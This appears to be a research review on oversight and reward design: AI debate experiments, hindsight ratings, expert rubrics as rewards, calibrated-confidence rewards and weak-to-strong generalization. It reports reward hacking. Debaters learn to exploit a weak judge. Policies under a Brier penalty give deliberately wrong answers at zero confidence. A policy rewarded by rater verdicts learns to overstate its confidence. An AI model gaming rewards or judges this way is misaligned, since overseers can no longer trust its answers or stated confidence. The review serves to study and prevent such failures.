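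Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked the solutions much less often once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. The specialists in the *DeepFact* pilot who deferred to an earlier annotator made much the same mistake. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish the rule, but a developer could test both conditions cheaply before running debates. It could also skip the later rounds, because a single independent critique achieved nearly all of the benefit.

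*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and found that they judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. When the adviser argued against the mainstream group's beliefs, that group's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life, and had about half of their judges start with a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy stayed at about 50% with a single adviser. The debate percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 judges being correct before the debate and 53 after.

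A preference model trained on answers like these would, on average, switch from favouring the false claim to favouring the true one, but most judges may still have been wrong on some subjects. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related claims the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the experiment provides no real evidence that the benefit carried over.

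Language models gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Combining several model judges did not reliably help. When similar judges discussed a claim, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. For human judges, a weighted vote after the debate worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

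A few groups have also trained models through debate. In their review of this work, Carro and colleagues mention an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They credit Kenton and colleagues with the first evidence, in 2026, that training by debate leads to less exploitation of the reward than standard training on a language model's ratings. These results are more informative than accurate verdicts alone because they concern the trained model itself. But researchers can check answers in maths, and we don't know how often a judge would be fooled on questions where nobody can check them.

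### Judging after the consequences

Some errors are hard to spot in an answer but obvious once someone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the earlier project behind the shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit*, therefore delayed the rating. The rater first saw a simulation of what happened after the conversation, such as the customer buying the product and finding out whether it had the promised feature. A language model played the customer and gave the ratings, and the researchers trained policies with both PPO and DPO.

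Training on ratings given in hindsight greatly reduced the conflict between satisfying customers and finding them the right product. When people then used the assistants, those who had the version trained on hindsight ratings reached their goals more often and were also more satisfied. The evidence goes further than an improvement in ratings because the study measured whether the trained policy served people better.

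The simulation worked because the researchers had decided in advance which features each product had. To simulate the result of following medical advice, a model would have to accurately assess whether the advice is good, which is the original problem. A developer could wait for real outcomes instead, but the harm from a bad investment or an unsuitable treatment may take years to appear, and other causes will have affected the result by then. Errors that nobody ever notices would still not be penalised.

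### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric lists things that a good answer should contain or avoid, with points for each. Experts need to write it only once for each prompt, and a language model can then check any number of answers against it. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with more than 48,000 criteria in all. Some criteria deduct points for mistakes. HealthBench tests finished models, but the same kind of score can also serve as a reward.

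Gunjal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of the available points that an answer earns:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

A rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose of a medicine, 3 for a warning about side effects and 2 for clarity. A clear answer that includes the warning but gets the dose wrong scores 5 of 10 points, or 0.5, and improving its style can't raise that score.

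Language models wrote the criteria in this experiment, guided by reference answers. On HealthBench, the resulting policy scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a language model's single overall rating. Some of that advantage may arise because the test and the reward both count criteria met. The policy also improved by 7% on GPQA's science questions, which is better evidence that its answers became more correct.

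A rubric can miss errors that its writer didn't anticipate. If an answer meets all three criteria in the example but adds an invented clinical trial, it still scores 1. An expert reading the answer might catch the invention, but a rubric written beforehand can penalise it only if one of the criteria covers false claims in general. Even then, the language model that applies the rubric has to recognise the false claim by itself, much as a preference model would.

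### Automatic checks and honest confidence

Where a program can check answers, training should make the policy more accurate, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness. But a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't penalise guessing or reward admitting doubt. A policy trained this way can become more accurate and still sound equally sure of every answer.

One remedy is to have the policy state the probability that its answer is right, and to score that number as well. Let c be the stated probability, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, is the penalty (c − z)². If the answer is in fact right with probability p, the expected penalty is

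p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The policy's choice of c affects only the first term, which is smallest when c = p, so the policy does best by stating the true probability. A policy that is right 70% of the time expects a penalty of 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%. Leng and colleagues saw stated confidence rise towards certainty when a biased preference model scored it, whereas this penalty discourages overconfidence.

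The second term creates a loophole. It is zero when p = 1, but also when p = 0, so a policy can avoid the whole penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. An earlier method by Damani and colleagues closes the loophole by adding 1 point for a correct answer. The expected reward for an honest policy is then

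p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so the policy gains by answering as well as it can.

If the penalty is multiplied by k, the expected reward becomes p − k·p(1 − p). For k = 2 this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The policy then does better to give up on the question and report zero confidence. Any k up to 1 avoids this problem.

Tan and colleagues worked out which other rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honesty is the best strategy at every probability if

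f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1.

This makes f rise with confidence and g fall. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, the policy has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the gap can only widen as confidence rises. With k = 2, a right answer given with zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so that reward does not meet this condition.

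They then trained small models, with at most about 4 billion parameters, to see whether the loophole matters in practice. One test used questions about several short texts, two of which the researchers had removed at random, so some questions were very hard. Qwen 2.5 3B gave the right answer in these shares of cases:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
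| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the policy stopped answering correctly altogether. With the double penalty, its correct answers fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which fits the prediction that it gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. The loophole doesn't always lower accuracy much, though. The double penalty drove accuracy almost to zero on one set of maths problems but hardly affected it on another.

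The safe version gave about the same accuracy as rewarding correctness alone. On the maths set where Tan and colleagues plotted the results, the trained policy's stated confidence also matched its accuracy well. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident policy.

A policy can match its confidence to its accuracy on average by stating the same number every time, but this doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, when they trained Qwen3-8B with the safe reward. The model's calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. From an easier set of maths problems to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

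They attribute this to the models' behaviour before training. Three models from different developers gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers the policy produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues show that the push towards or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the policy already states it, so values it almost never states remain rare.

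Their remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 65% and a wrong one 15%, so the average target across the answers is 30%. The model learns to state these targets but imitates only the reasoning in correct answers. According to the paper, this improved calibration and how well confidence separated right from wrong answers for all five training methods they tried, across 16 sets of questions, with about the same accuracy.

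All of this requires an answer key. If a rater's verdict replaces z, the same algebra shows that the policy maximises its expected reward by stating the probability that the rater will accept its answer. Suppose the policy is right 60% of the time, and raters accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. They accept 74% of its answers, so the policy does best by claiming to be 74% sure. The reward for honesty would teach it to overstate its confidence by 14 points, and it would still appear well calibrated when measured against the ratings.

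### Learning more than the labels contain

Since none of these methods removes every error from the ratings, it matters whether a strong model can learn from weak labels without copying their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the difference between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels the student had recovered:

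gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

The student nearly always did better than its supervisor. On ordinary language tasks it often recovered a large part of the gap, and up to about 80% when the researchers trained it to favour its own confident answers over the labels. For preference models, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. For example, if the weak preference model predicted 60% of choices and the ceiling was 70%, the student would reach about 61%.

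The student's advantage is easiest to understand when the supervisor's errors look random to the student, because it can't learn a rule that reproduces them. But a strong model can easily learn to prefer confident or long answers if its supervisor does. That may be one reason preference models recovered so little, though Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

Later work on supervising stronger models also suggests that help for evaluators has limits. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. For a given difference in ability, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the difference grew.

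The "correct" labels in the preference-model experiment were people's choices between ChatGPT's answers, so a student that recovered the whole gap would also have learned to predict people's mistakes. Gao and colleagues' gold model shares this limitation.
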